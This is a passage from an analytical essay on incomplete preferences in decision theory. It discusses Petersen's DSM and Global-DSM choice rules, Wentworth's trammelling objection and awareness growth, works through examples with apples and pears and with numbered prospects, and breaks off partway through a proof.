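There is some reason to reject it, because Petersen states the worry as one about how agents come to behave, but his answer is about what they are permitted to do.

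### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth made this complaint in the comments on the post a couple of months after it appeared. On his understanding of DSM, which he calls rough, the agent somehow picks a permissible plan at time zero and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen's defence then seems to be that this is not trammelling because nobody can tell before time zero which complete preferences the agent will end up with.

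Wentworth objects by applying the same reasoning to preferences over prospects. Someone could grant that an agent's preferences will become complete over time, but deny that this is trammelling because we can't know in advance which complete preferences will result. That would redefine the word and ignore the original problem. Wentworth concludes that DSM does not prevent trammelling and only moves all of it to the start. He was thinking of AI systems that should accept being shut down, and for that purpose he doubted that the difference between "mandatory" and "actually chosen" matters.

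In *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David, who share a pizza, sign a contract in advance because both expect to gain. Picking a plan at time zero may resemble that commitment, but neither tree here offers a gain of that kind. If one subagent likes A best and another likes B best, no mixture of A and B is better for both than some other mixture, and including A− only makes things worse. So if an agent using DSM settles on a ranking in these trees, the incentive that Wentworth and Lorell described is not the reason.

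Wentworth's description is still accurate in one important respect. An agent that follows DSM through a known tree without chance events always ends with a strongly maximal result. For any such result, some full ranking respects all of the agent's preferences and places nothing in the tree above it. An agent with that ranking could have made all the same choices, so each completed run looks like the work of an agent with complete preferences.

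The claim that this happens at time zero is less accurate. A naive agent reconsiders its plan at every choice point, so in the three-choice tree without a fee, it might plan to finish with A, take A twice, and then take B. Until the third choice, nothing about the agent or its situation determines whether its run will fit a ranking with A on top or one with B on top. Wentworth's picture fits a resolute agent, which carries out the plan it picked at the start, or a naive agent that has to pay a fee to change its mind.

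### Petersen's reply

Petersen answers that the set of permissible options has not shrunk, and that a single choice is too little evidence to attribute a full ranking to the agent. Suppose the agent picks B from A, A+ and B. If it strictly preferred B to A+, it would have to pick B whenever it faced the same three options, but it might pick A+ next time.

Indifference between A+ and B fits both of those choices, so Petersen rules it out by improving B slightly to B+, which the agent still cannot compare with A+. If the agent were indifferent between A+ and B, it would have to take B+ from a set containing A+, B and B+, but it may take A+. Indifference therefore predicts the agent's permissible choices from the first set of options but not from the second, whereas incomplete preferences predict both.

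Petersen then applies this to sequences. Even if we think of the agent as choosing a whole path at time zero, it is making just one choice from a set of paths. Picking a path to B doesn't show that the agent has a full ranking, just as picking B from a set of three options doesn't.

This reply depends heavily on the word "might". An agent that breaks every tie in favour of B, taking the best available version of B whenever there is one, follows DSM in every known tree without chance events, because the result it picks is always strongly maximal. Yet it makes exactly the same choices as an agent that ranks every version of B above every version of A. Petersen accepts that an agent with two permissible options might always choose one, always choose the other, or switch back and forth. DSM therefore neither requires nor prevents the agent from behaving as though it had a full ranking. Whether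 it does so depends on how it breaks ties, which Bradley explains by factors other than preference.

People sometimes break ties in a way that resembles Wentworth's picture. Psychologists call it "coherent arbitrariness" when a person's first valuation is arbitrary but later ones are consistent with it. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) explains both this pattern and people's tendency to stick with what they already have through a rational analysis of decisions with incomplete preferences. If that analysis is right, an agent's choices after an arbitrary start can look as if they came from a complete ranking while its preferences remain incomplete.

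### A new and unconnected choice

Neither the three-choice tree nor the single-souring tree contains trammelling in Petersen's sense, where the set of permissible options shrinks. It is harder to say whether they contain it in Wentworth's sense, where the agent behaves as if it ranked all its options, because a full ranking accounts for everything the agent does in each tree.

In the single-souring tree, a ranking that puts A and B level and A− below them permits exactly the results that DSM permits. We can construct such a ranking for any known tree without chance events by putting all the strongly maximal results level at the top and everything else below them. So an observer who watches an agent in only one such tree cannot tell DSM with a gap from ordinary choice with a tie, even if they know which results are permissible as well as which one the agent picked.

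The difference shows up only when we look at another choice. Suppose the agent has finished the single-souring tree with B. Later it faces a fresh choice that has no connection with the first, and nothing it gained or gave up before affects what it can get now. What it may do depends on whether its preferences have changed:

| New choice | If A and B have become level | If B has risen above every version of A | If the gap is still open |
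|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | either | B | either |
| B or A− | B | B | either |
| A+ or B | A+ | B | either |

If the agent is trammelled in Wentworth's sense and the effect lasts, its choices should match one of the two middle columns or some other full ranking. Petersen's account predicts the right-hand column. A new tree has no earlier choice sets, so condition (b) does not restrict the agent's first choice, and it may take A− over B, a swap it had to refuse in the single-souring tree.

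This suggests a way to show that a gap is still open. Suppose that on separate occasions the agent takes A− when it could have had B, and takes B when it could have had A+. No stable full ranking can account for both choices. It would have to place A− at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A+, although the agent prefers A+ to A−. An agent that made the same two moves within one known tree, going from A+ to B and then to A−, would have taken a sure loss, and DSM forbids that. So the behaviour that would reveal the gap is behaviour that DSM allows only across choices that the agent treats as separate. (If the agent never behaves this way, that proves nothing, since it may simply break ties consistently.)

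However, it is not obvious when two choices are separate. Petersen and Chen treat any further decision as a continuation of the same tree, so if the agent foresaw both choices, it should have planned for them together. Whether its two picks were a mistake then depends on what counts as the result. If it keeps what it gets from both choices and the order does not matter, it ends up with A− and B when it could have had A+ and B, and so does worse by its own preferences. The agent with three free choices between A and B avoids this problem only because it keeps nothing from the first two.

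## Choices whose results add up

In the trees so far, the agent keeps only what it holds at the end. But people often keep the results of every choice, as when someone picks a job and then a flat. Petersen gives an example of this kind in the discussion below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent first chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both picks. As before, it cannot compare any version of A with any version of B.

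Suppose A is a concert ticket and A+ is a ticket for a better seat, and B and B+ are a smaller and a larger restaurant voucher. The agent knows from the start that it will face both choices. Petersen assumes that what the agent gets in one round does not affect how it ranks the items in the other. The agent therefore prefers any pair to the same pair with a worse seat or a smaller voucher, and it has no preference between two pairs that differ only in that one has a ticket where the other has a voucher.

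| First pick | Second pick | Permissible at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | Yes |
| A | B | No, because B+ and A+ together are better |
| B+ | A+ | Yes |
| B+ | B | Yes |

The second row holds only if the order of the picks doesn't matter. An agent that takes the ordinary seat and then the small voucher could have had the large voucher and the better seat, which is better on both counts. If the two picks were presents for different friends, this comparison would fail. The first friend would get the large voucher instead of the ordinary seat, the second would get the better seat instead of the small voucher, and the agent ranks neither change. All four pairs would then be permissible. Petersen writes the results as ordered pairs but counts only three as maximal, so he must be treating the order as irrelevant.

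Suppose the agent takes A first. It can still reach A with A+, or A with B. It has no preference between these pairs, because it cannot compare A+ with B, so both are strongly maximal at this point. But only A with A+ was in the initial choice set, so condition (b) of DSM excludes the other pair and the agent has to take A+. If it takes B+ first, both remaining pairs were in the initial choice set, so it may take either A+ or B.

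So the gap between A+ and B closes for the agent that took A first but not for the other agent, although they differ only in their first pick. The agent that took A behaves from then on as if it ranked A at least as high as B+. Since A+ is better than A, and B+ is better than B, that ranking would put A+ above B. Taking B+ first fits a ranking with B+ at least as high as A, which doesn't settle how A+ compares with B.

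This case involves no trammelling by Petersen's measure, because A with B was never permissible. But for someone who cares about behaviour, it is worse than the three free choices between A and B, where no choice affected any later one.

### Four rounds of apples and pears

A longer, hypothetical case shows how much one choice can determine others. In each of four rounds, the agent takes either one apple or some pears. The rounds offer 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 pears, in that order. The agent keeps everything it takes and knows all the offers in advance. It prefers one total to another only if the first has at least as much of each fruit and more of at least one, so it cannot compare three apples with three pears, or with thirty.

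There are 16 plans. For any given number of apples, the agent does best to take its pears in the rounds that offer the most, and every other way of getting that number of apples leaves it with fewer pears. Only five plans are therefore strongly maximal:

| Apples | Pears | Rounds in which the agent takes pears | Value of an apple, in pears, at which this total is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | None | 4 or more |
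| 3 | 4 | Fourth | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 6 | Third and fourth | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Second, third and fourth | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0 | 7.5 | All | 0.5 or less |

The last column shows that each surviving plan is what an agent with a fixed exchange rate between apples and pears would choose. An agent that values an apple at three pears, for example, takes the apple whenever the alternative is two pears or fewer, and ends with three apples and four pears.

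If the agent takes half a pear in the first round, it must take pears in every later round, because the only permissible plan that starts that way has no apples. By the last round it holds 3.5 pears and can add one apple or four pears. It does not prefer 7.5 pears to an apple and 3.5 pears, but it must take the pears because at the start it could have planned for an apple and seven pears, which is better than an apple and 3.5 pears. If it instead takes the apple in each of the first three rounds, it may choose either option in the fourth.

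If the agent takes pears in one round and an apple in another round that offered more pears, it could have had the same number of apples and more pears by doing the reverse. So taking pears in one round commits the agent to taking pears wherever the offer is more generous, and taking an apple commits it to taking an apple wherever the offer of pears is less generous. The order of the rounds therefore affects how much an early choice restricts later ones. If the offers ran from four pears down to half a pear, taking an apple in the first round would commit the agent to apples throughout, while taking pears would leave four of the five plans open.

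An agent that reconsiders its plan at each round may not know what exchange rate its choices imply until the rounds are nearly over, so here too some of the narrowing happens after time zero.

Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down does not help here if the agent applies it to single items. Suppose an agent turns down an apple for half a pear. The policy allows it to take an apple over a whole pear in the next round, since the second apple is no worse than the first. The agent then has one apple and half a pear, when it could have had one apple and one pear. The policy has to apply to totals, as DSM does by comparing plans by their final outcomes.

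The agent in this example has about as large a gap between apples and pears as it could have. Thornley suggests thinking of incomplete preferences as imprecise exchange rates, and most real gaps presumably cover a narrower range of rates. Suppose the agent is sure that an apple is worth at least three quarters of a pear and at most three pears, and prefers one total to another when the first is better at every rate in that range. It then takes the apple in the first round and the four pears in the last, whatever it does in between. In the middle two rounds, it may choose any combination except one pear over an apple followed by an apple over two pears.

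### A total that no exchange rate supports

When results add up, DSM does not always leave the agent with a fixed exchange rate, although it does in the four-round example. Suppose the agent has only two rounds, and takes one apple or one pear in the first and three apples or four pears in the second. As before, it prefers one total to another only if the preferred total has no less of either fruit and more of at least one.

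| First round | Second round | Total | Value of an apple, in pears, at which this total is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 apples | 4 apples | 4/3 or more |
| Pear | 3 apples | 3 apples, 1 pear | None |
| Apple | 4 pears | 1 apple, 4 pears | 1 to 4/3 |
| Pear | 4 pears | 5 pears | 1 or less |

No total here has at least as much of both fruits as another, so all four plans are permissible. Whatever the agent takes in the first round, it may take either option in the second.

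An agent with a fixed exchange rate takes the pear in the first round only if an apple is worth at most one pear to it, and takes three apples over four pears only if an apple is worth at least one and a third pears. No rate satisfies both conditions, so an agent that ends with three apples and a pear has followed DSM but not a fixed exchange rate.

The swap from the four-round case is not available here, because the two rounds differ in size. If the agent goes from one pear and three apples to one apple and four pears, it loses two apples and gains three pears, and it does not rank those two bundles.

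However, a complete ranking can still put three apples and a pear on top. For example, a cook whose recipe takes exactly three apples and one pear, and who cares about other fruit only once the recipe is complete, has complete preferences and would make the same two choices. The value she puts on an apple depends on what else she has. So this tree refutes the claim that DSM drives the agent towards a constant rate of exchange, but not the weaker claim from the previous section that some full ranking fits every completed run in a known tree without chance events.

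One way to close the gap is a stricter choice rule, which permits a total only if it is best at some exchange rate that the agent's preferences leave open. This rule would exclude three apples and a pear, so an agent that took the pear in the first round would have to take the four pears in the second. DSM is more permissive because it excludes a total only if some other single total is better.

The other is a chance device, such as a die that lets the agent plan for four apples with probability two thirds, and for one apple and four pears with probability one third. On average the agent would get three apples and one and a third pears, which is more than three apples and one pear. An agent that cares about average amounts would prefer the gamble. This resembles the randomised contract in *Why Not Subagents?*, which also improves on a fixed arrangement by mixing two others. But we can't infer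 from an agent's preferences between definite totals that it cares about averages. The cook would refuse the gamble, since it never gives her what the recipe needs. The question does not arise in a tree without chance events.

### Do larger trees close more gaps?

Thornley had used small decision trees to show that an agent with gaps need not do worse than one without them. In their discussion of the pizza example, Wentworth objected that these examples depend on an unstated assumption that many trades will never come up. He expected the problem they raise to matter much less in a larger world with many more opportunities to trade.

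Petersen replies that his results hold for a decision tree of any size or complexity, as long as the tree faithfully represents the agent's situation and the agent applies the right principles to it.

This is correct about what he proved, but the theorem doesn't establish how many plans are strongly maximal or how an agent following one of them would appear to an observer. We can work this out for larger trees using the apples and pears.

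If an agent chooses between one apple and some pears in each of n rounds, at a different exchange rate each time, there are 2ⁿ plans, of which n + 1 are permissible. For 20 rounds, that is 21 plans out of 1,048,576. Each permissible plan fits a fixed exchange rate, and the closer together the offered rates are, the more precisely an observer can work out the agent's apparent rate. The number of permissible totals grows with n, so in one sense the agent has more to choose from, but almost every combination of choices is impermissible.

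Gaps close in behaviour when the results of choices add up and the terms of exchange vary, as they presumably would in Wentworth's larger world with its many trades. A large number of choices is not enough by itself. If all 20 rounds offered one apple or one pear, every plan would be permissible and no pick would constrain another. The hundred choices between A and B in the previous section also leave the agent free to the end, because only the last choice counts.

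The tree with three apples and a pear is a better test of Wentworth's suggestion, since DSM permitted every choice there. Suppose the agent goes through its two rounds three times and keeps all the fruit. If it always takes the pear and then the three apples, it ends with nine apples and three pears. It could have had nine apples and four pears by never taking the pear in the small rounds and taking the four pears in one of the large ones. Under DSM, an agent that takes the single pear all three times must also take the four pears all three times, whereas taking the pear in the original tree did not restrict its next choice.

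Of the 64 plans in this six-round tree, 57 are still permissible. They lead to 13 different totals, six of which fit no fixed exchange rate, so the effect is mild at first, but it is much stronger with 100 repetitions. An agent that ever takes the three apples over the four pears may then take the single pear in at most two of the 100 small rounds. If it took three single pears, it could switch them for apples and switch three apples for four pears in another round, ending with one more pear and the same number of apples. Every permissible run therefore differs by no more than two choices out of 200 from one that a fixed exchange rate would produce.

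In cases like this Wentworth is right about behaviour. The small tree is not a reliable guide to the larger one, and DSM makes the agent's choices consistent, because any other pattern would waste fruit. Petersen's theorem holds for both trees, but Wentworth's reading of trammelling has more weight in the larger tree than in trees with two or three choices.

Wentworth also noticed that in Thornley's examples the agent is merely indifferent between keeping its gaps and turning them into preferences. The same is true here, because an agent that adopted some exchange rate at the start of the four rounds would reach a total that DSM permits anyway, and so would lose nothing by its own preferences. Thornley grants that this is a problem for anyone who wants the gaps to last. An agent has reason to resist a change that would reverse one of its preferences, but turning a gap into a preference never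 makes it choose something it now ranks lower. Thornley had not yet found a solution to this.

### Building an agent with complete preferences instead

In the discussion below Petersen's post, a reader asked why gaps in preferences matter if some complete ranking fits any run of choices. The reader wanted a decision tree in which an agent with incomplete preferences acts in a way that no agent with complete preferences could. Petersen answered with the choices among A, A+, B and B+ that he also used to argue against Wentworth. The reader then asked whether these were successive choices. The usual justification for expected utility theory covers preferences over final outcomes, so an example that relies on preferences over intermediate states would prove little.

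Petersen responded with the pair example. Its final outcomes are pairs, so it involves no intermediate states. If we describe the agent as indifferent between A and B+, then A must be better than B, because B+ is, and A+ must be better still. We would then predict that the agent never ends with B+ and B, but it may do so.

No other ranking of the four items does better. To permit both A with A+ and B+ with A+, a ranking must put A level with B+. To permit both B+ with A+ and B+ with B, it must put A+ level with B. But B is below B+, so A+ would then be worse than A.

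A ranking of whole pairs can avoid this by tying the three permissible pairs for first place. It then permits the same results as DSM, but only until one of those pairs improves slightly. If the first round offered an even larger voucher, the ranking would require the agent to take it, since any improvement breaks a tie, whereas the agent with a gap could still take the ticket.

The reader accepted that incomplete preferences are useful for predicting what an agent will do, but thought they add nothing for someone designing an agent. They argued that if an agent with complete preferences could have produced the same behaviour, we may as well build that agent. Another commenter has similarly argued that if a capable agent with incomplete preferences is possible, an equally capable agent with complete preferences usually is too, and will often be simpler to build.

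The argument does not justify its step from "every run fits some ranking" to "some ranking fits every run". An exchange rate of one and a half is enough for a designer who only wants the agent to finish the four rounds with two apples and six pears, but no single exchange rate is enough for a designer who wants an agent that might finish with any of the five totals.

Thornley tried to find a sequence of trades that would distinguish the two kinds of agent. His agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then declines to trade A for B+. The first trade seems to show that it likes B at least as much as A, and so prefers B+ to A. But, as someone objected, an agent that ranks A highest could make the same choices if only the final holding counts, because it doesn't have to take the shortest route to A.

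As we saw with the fresh choices after the single-souring tree, behaviour that no full ranking can produce has to come from choices with separate results. One example is keeping A when B+ is on offer and, on another occasion, keeping B when A+ is on offer. A designer might want this behaviour in an agent that is meant not to go out of its way to cross from one side of a gap to the other. But these are the two choices in Petersen's pair example, where DSM forbids the agent to stay put twice. So the designer gets this behaviour only when the agent does not add the results together or does not foresee both choices.

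A designer could still try to imitate the gap with complete preferences by having the agent draw a new ranking at random for each decision tree. In the four-round case, a random exchange rate would give every total that DSM permits, with whatever probabilities the designer likes. In the two-round case, the draw would sometimes have to produce a ranking like the cook's. This would work, but an agent whose ranking changes from one tree to the next does not have complete preferences in the critics' sense. An observer who compared its choices across trees would conclude that it had a gap.

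## New options that appear after a choice has been made

In every tree so far, the agent knew from the start which choices it would face and where each one led. Suppose instead that it chooses B over A, believing that either would be final. It then finds that it can swap B for something else, so the tree continues past the point where the agent thought it ended.

The appearance of new options after a choice is a form of awareness growth, which *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* models as a decision tree that grows. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An agent may therefore be unaware of something because it lacks the concepts or has temporarily forgotten it. It can also be unaware of its own options. When Iceland built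 its first hydropower plant in 1904, imported coal seemed to some a viable alternative, but the people deciding presumably had no idea that wind or sunlight could one day supply large amounts of energy.

### Why the plans made at the start no longer help

Petersen's case against trammelling in known trees is that whatever the agent refuses later, it would already have refused at the start.

To show why this fails under unawareness, Petersen compares two agents. Both prefer A to A−, have a gap between B and each of these, and give up A for B. Both then face a choice between B and A−. The first agent knew that a chance event might lead to an offer of A−. A was available when it made its plans, so every permissible plan that took it to B included refusing A−. The second agent had never thought of the offer when it chose between A and B, so its plan did not cover A−. Both agents may refuse A−,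 but only the first would be following a plan by doing so.

We can't get around this by supposing that the second agent gave the offer some tiny probability. The economist Piermont argues that because unawareness produces its own patterns of preference, no model based on uncertainty will capture it, however complex.

An agent could also keep to its original plan and ignore whatever it discovers. *Open-minded updatelessness* calls such an agent closed-mindedly updateless. The agent is dynamically consistent, but ignoring discoveries is clearly undesirable if its original view of the world left out something important. For example, an agent that had resolved to end with B would refuse a newly discovered chance to swap B for B+, and so miss a sure gain.

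Condition (b) of DSM, which favours plans with a better earlier record, does not settle the matter either. B was in the agent's initial choice set and A− was not, so if we apply the condition mechanically, the agent must keep B. But A+ was not in that set either, so the agent would also have to refuse A+ and every other new prospect that it does not rank against B, merely because B was available first. A prospect's absence from an earlier choice set should count against it only if the agent knew about the prospect at the time.

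### Old prospects by new routes

Adding a branch to the tree does little harm when the branch leads only to prospects that the agent already knew it could reach. Suppose the first tree ends in A, A− or B, and the agent may choose A or B. If it takes B and then finds that it can swap B for A, it may swap or keep B. If it swaps and then finds that it can go back to B, it may do that too, however often the offers recur.

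Petersen's Proposition 7 is the general result that choice under awareness growth remains arbitrary in trees without chance events, as long as the set of available prospects is fixed. Here "arbitrary" means that the agent's preferences and the rule permit more than one option. The result does not require transitivity.

Like the proof for known trees, this one relies on Set Contraction. Let S be the set of prospects in the tree that the agent first saw, and M the strongly maximal ones among them. The agent heads for some prospect X in M. When the tree grows, the agent can reach a subset S′ of S that still contains X. Take any other prospect Y in both M and S′. Y survived elimination in S, and S′ adds no new prospects, so Y survives elimination in S′ too. Y's earlier record is also as good as X's, because both were acceptable at the start, so condition (b) does not exclude Y. Without chance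 events, we can judge a plan by the prospect it leads to, so a new route to Y has the same record as the old one. The agent may therefore pick any prospect still within reach that it was permitted to pick at the start.

Prospects outside M remain impermissible, because X has a better record than any of them. If the new branch had offered A− instead of A, the agent would have had to keep B, as in the single-souring tree, and Petersen would again not count this as trammelling.

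### Regrets that a full ranking would not prevent, and some that it would

An agent that discovers new prospects can wish it had chosen differently. For example, it might take A and then learn that B would have led to A+, which is better than A but no longer available. Petersen attributes this to the agent's ignorance, because it also happens to agents with complete preferences. His example is an agent that is indifferent between A and B, happens to pick A, and regrets it. An agent that ranks A above B is even worse off, because it always takes A, whereas an agent with a preferential gap between A and B might have chosen B and found A+.

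Petersen also has an example where a full ranking would have helped. Suppose the agent prefers A to C and C to B, and has a gap between A and B. These preferences are Suzumura consistent but not transitive. The agent sees only A and B at first, may take either, and takes B. It then discovers that it can swap B for C, which it prefers, so it swaps. It ends with C when it could have had A, which it likes better. This time the discovery revealed nothing better than A, so the outcome was not due to ignorance of a better prospect. Any complete and transitive ranking that keeps A above C and C above B must put A above B, so an agent with such a ranking would have taken A at the start without knowing about C.

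If the agent had known the whole tree, it would have avoided this too. Strong maximality removes C because A is better, and B because C is better, which leaves only A. Petersen's results for known trees therefore don't need transitivity. But an unaware agent can't use C to rule out B before it has thought of C, so Petersen assumes transitive preferences when new prospects can appear. The agent then prefers A to B from the start and never takes B.

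Petersen's results for new prospects assume transitive preferences, but Bradley thinks that intransitive preferences can be reasonable. In his example, a teacher ranks Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol, but does not rank Ann against Carol. Suppose she has a prize to give to Ann or Carol, and chooses Carol. She then learns that she may still transfer the prize to Bob, but not to Ann. Because she ranks Bob and Carol level, she might transfer it, and the prize would then go to a student she ranks below Ann. Transitivity would have prevented this by requiring her to rank Ann above Carol. If Bradley is right that she need not do so, some reasonable agents may have regrets that a full ranking would have prevented, and Petersen's results do not cover these agents.

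### An option that arrives too late

Transitivity does not solve every problem with new prospects. Suppose again that the agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. It chooses B over A, believing that B is final, and then learns that it can swap B for A−. Its transitive preferences permit the swap. If it makes the swap, it ends up with something worse than A, even though it could have kept B and nothing it has seen is better than B.

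This differs from the regret about A+ because the agent can still avoid the bad result after the discovery, but only by keeping B. That requirement closes a gap even by Petersen's measure, because the agent does not rank B against A−, no earlier plan had excluded A−, and the agent could have taken either option if it had come across the two without having seen A. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling and calls it a special property of unawareness.

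No other choice rule could avoid both the loss and the closed gap. If a rule lets the agent swap A for B at the start and B for A− later, the agent can end up with A− after giving up A. A rule that prevents this must forbid one of the two swaps, and each is between options that the agent does not rank against each other. A cautious rule might forbid the first swap, but then the gap between A and B closes even if A− never becomes available. It seems better to forbid the second, so that a gap closes only when the agent would otherwise risk a loss.

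Petersen's extended rule, Global-DSM, forbids the second swap. A plan is permissible under this rule if it meets two conditions:

- (i) it is strongly maximal among the plans available now;
- (ii) if it is not also strongly maximal in the whole tree that the agent has seen so far, then neither is any other plan that meets (i).

The whole tree seen so far contains A, B and A−. B is strongly maximal in it and A− is not, so the agent must keep B. If the new option had been A+ instead of A−, both B and A+ would have been strongly maximal, and the agent could have taken either. Unlike the mechanical use of condition (b), Global-DSM does not favour a prospect merely because it is familiar.

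The tree seen so far includes only prospects that the agent knew, at some point along the way, it could reach. Petersen leaves out anything the agent learns about branches it has already passed, because including it could leave the rule undefined or close gaps for no good reason. Suppose the agent took A over B, and now learns that B would have led on to A+. A+ is no longer available, but the agent can still swap A for B. If A+ counted, A would no longer be strongly maximal in the whole tree while B still would be, so the agent would have to give up A for B because of an outcome it never knew it could have.

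Gustafsson's objection, that an option the agent can no longer get should not influence its choice, has more force against Global-DSM than against DSM. An agent that refuses A− in a known tree can at least say that it is carrying out its plan. Here, the only thing that distinguishes A− from B is that the agent once had A and gave it up. A defender of Global-DSM has to hold that it matters whether an agent's choices together leave it with less than it knew it could have had. That is what opportunism requires, so the disagreement is again about separability.

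### Which gaps close

Petersen's Proposition 8 covers a naive agent who uses Global-DSM, has transitive preferences and faces no chance events. No matter how the agent's awareness grows, it may take any of the available prospects if they are mutually incomparable and no prospect, including those it never encounters, is strictly better than any of them.

Suppose, for contradiction, that X and Y are two such prospects and Global-DSM permits only X. Both meet condition (i), so Y must fail condition (ii). This means that X is strongly maximal in the whole tree seen so far and Y is not. With transitive preferences, Y can fail to be strongly maximal only if the agent prefers something in that tree to Y, which contradicts our assumption that nothing is better than Y.

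This guarantee holds whatever the agent discovers, so its conditions are hard to meet. Suppose the agent's prospects run from A1 to A10 and from B1 to B10. It prefers higher numbers to lower ones within each letter but cannot compare any A with any B. Of the 100 A-B pairs, the proposition covers only the pair A10 and B10. Other pairs can also stay open, depending on what the agent has seen.

The definition of Global-DSM implies a rule, which Petersen does not state, for when the gap between two available prospects closes. Call a prospect beaten if the agent has seen another that it strictly prefers. Suppose the agent can choose only between X and Y, which are incomparable. Neither is better than the other, so both meet condition (i). Because preferences are transitive, a prospect is strongly maximal in the whole tree seen so far exactly when it is unbeaten. Condition (ii) therefore excludes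 X only if X is beaten and Y is not. So the gap closes exactly when one of the two is beaten and the other isn't.

Under Global-DSM, a prospect the agent has seen but can no longer get works like the extra option in a violation of Set Expansion. The agent chooses between B and A− as if A were still available, except that it can't take A.

Now take the numbered prospects, and suppose that the agent chooses between A5 and B5, believes that either is final, and takes B5. What it may do next depends on which offer it discovers:

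- If it can swap B5 for A3, it must keep B5, because A5 beats A3 and nothing it has seen beats B5.
- If it can swap B5 for A5, it may do either, because neither is beaten.
- If it can swap B5 for A7, it may do either, for the same reason.

Suppose that A7 turns up and the agent takes it. Petersen's examples stop after a single discovery, so the next step extends them by applying Global-DSM again with A5, B5 and A7 all in the tree seen so far. If the agent can now swap A7 for B4, it must keep A7, because B5 beats B4. If it can swap A7 for B6, it may do either. The same table applies to any pair that the agent might be left with at this point:

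| | B4 | B5 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A6** | either | B5 | B6 |
| **A7** | A7 | either | either |
| **A8** | A8 | either | either |

The agent only has to remember the best A and the best B it has seen, not which of them it took. If it had kept B5 and refused A7, the table would be the same. Before A7 was offered, the agent could have swapped B5 for A6, but afterwards it could not. So an offer can rule out a swap even if the agent turns the offer down.

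A closed gap can also reopen. If the agent later sees B8, then B5 is beaten as well as A6, and if only those two remain available, the agent may take either. Petersen paraphrases Global-DSM as the rule that the agent should never pick something if it knew that it could have had something better before. Taken literally, this would forbid both options. Condition (ii) avoids the problem because it makes a beaten option impermissible only if the agent can have an unbeaten one.

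An agent rarely has only two beaten options to choose from. If it can always keep what it holds, it always has an unbeaten option. Its first pick is unbeaten, and a discovery changes this only by offering something the agent prefers to its holding. No prospect from earlier in the tree can beat the best of these new offers, because by transitivity that prospect would also have beaten the holding. So the agent can take the best new offer and hold something unbeaten again.

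For such an agent, Global-DSM amounts to Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The two differ only if the agent can lose what it holds. Suppose the agent takes B5 and then A7, loses A7, and must choose between A3 and B4. It has already turned down A5 and B5, so Thornley's policy forbids both A3 and B4, but Global-DSM permits either.

### A run of choices that no full ranking fits

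When a decision tree has no chance events and is known in advance, some full ranking fits every completed run of choices. Under the rule, this can fail if an unforeseen branch appears.

Suppose the agent again chooses B5 over A5, believing the choice is final, and then finds that it can keep B5, swap it for B6, or go back to A5. It prefers B6 to B5, so it will not keep B5. It prefers nothing it has seen to A5 or to B6, so it may take either, and it goes back to A5. An agent with a full ranking could not have made both choices. It would choose B5 over A5 only if it ranked B5 at least as high as A5, so it would rank B6 above A5 and take B6.

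If the agent had known about the second choice, an observer could have explained the first as a step towards A5, but the agent believed that B5 was final. The agent has also lost nothing by its own preferences, since it has never seen anything better than A5. So awareness growth closes some gaps that would not count as closing under Petersen's rule for known trees, but it also lets an agent with gaps show them in a single run without being exploited.

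To recognise this behaviour, the observer has to know what the agent was aware of at each point. As with repeated choices between A and B, the rule permits the behaviour but does not require it, so an agent that always breaks ties the same way may never show it.

### Unforeseen branches with chance events

All of these results assume no chance events. Petersen leaves out trees that contain both chance events and unforeseen branches, for lack of time, but suspects including them would not change his main conclusions much. He also does not offer a full account of choice under unawareness, and points out that nobody has a satisfactory one for complete preferences either.

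Chance events make it harder to say what the agent could have had. Suppose it turns down a coin toss between A7 and A3 in order to take B5, and then learns that it can swap B5 for A5. If we count A7 as something it has seen, then A5 is beaten and the agent must keep B5, even though the toss might have given it A3 instead. Counting the gamble itself seems more faithful to Petersen's approach, since he compares plans, and a plan to toss the coin leads to a gamble. Then A5 is beaten only if the agent prefers the gamble to a certain A5, so whether the gap closes depends on the agent's attitude to risk as well as on its ranking of the As.

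Petersen's agents are also taken completely by surprise, which is not always realistic. Steele and Stefánsson point out that we can learn to tell when we are likely to become aware of something new, though we can never predict what it will be. They argue that the effects of anticipating such growth in awareness are quite predictable, and that we can model them without departing very far from standard Bayesian theory. An agent that expects its awareness to grow might have a reason to choose between A and B even though it cannot rank them, if it thinks one is more likely to lead to something better.

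## Options that fall into separate classes

Under Global-DSM, the gap between two available prospects closes when the agent has seen something better than one of them but nothing better than the other. The gap can therefore never close against a prospect if nothing is better than it. A theorem in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives the number of such prospects for preferences with a particular structure.

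Petersen illustrates the structure with prospects of the form (s, c), where s is a type and c is a number of coins. The agent can compare two prospects only if they have the same type, and then it prefers the one with more coins. Suppose there are three types, and every prospect has between one and ten coins. The agent prefers (1, 7) to (1, 6), but it has no preference between (1, 7) and (2, 6), or even between (1, 10) and (2, 1).

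The 30 prospects fall into three groups of ten, which Petersen calls comparability classes. Each prospect is comparable with every prospect in its class and with none outside it. Two prospects X and Y are comparable, written X ⋈ Y, when X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. Prospects divide into classes in this way only if ⋈ is transitive, meaning that X ⋈ Y and Y ⋈ Z imply X ⋈ Z. This holds in the coins example because prospects there are comparable exactly when they have the same type.

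### Proposition 9 and its proof

Let P be the set of all prospects over which the agent has preferences, including those it will never encounter. Call a prospect class-optimal if the agent likes it at least as much as every other prospect in its class, and let M be the set of class-optimal prospects. Here M contains (1, 10), (2, 10) and (3, 10).

Proposition 9 assumes that ≿ and ⋈ are both transitive and that there are no chance events. It says that, however the agent's awareness grows, a naive agent using Global-DSM has a guaranteed open choice between at least as many prospects as there are comparability classes. If P/⋈ is the set of classes, then in symbols:

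- |M| ≥ |P/⋈|;
- whenever a member of M is available, Global-DSM permits it.

The proof runs as follows:

1. Because ⋈ is transitive, it divides P into classes that do not overlap.
2. Take the best prospect from each class. Different classes supply different prospects, so M has at least as many members as there are classes.
3. Suppose that X is in M and available, but Global-DSM excludes it. Then X fails to be strongly maximal either among the available prospects or in the whole tree seen so far. Since preferences are transitive, the agent must strictly prefer some prospect Y to X.
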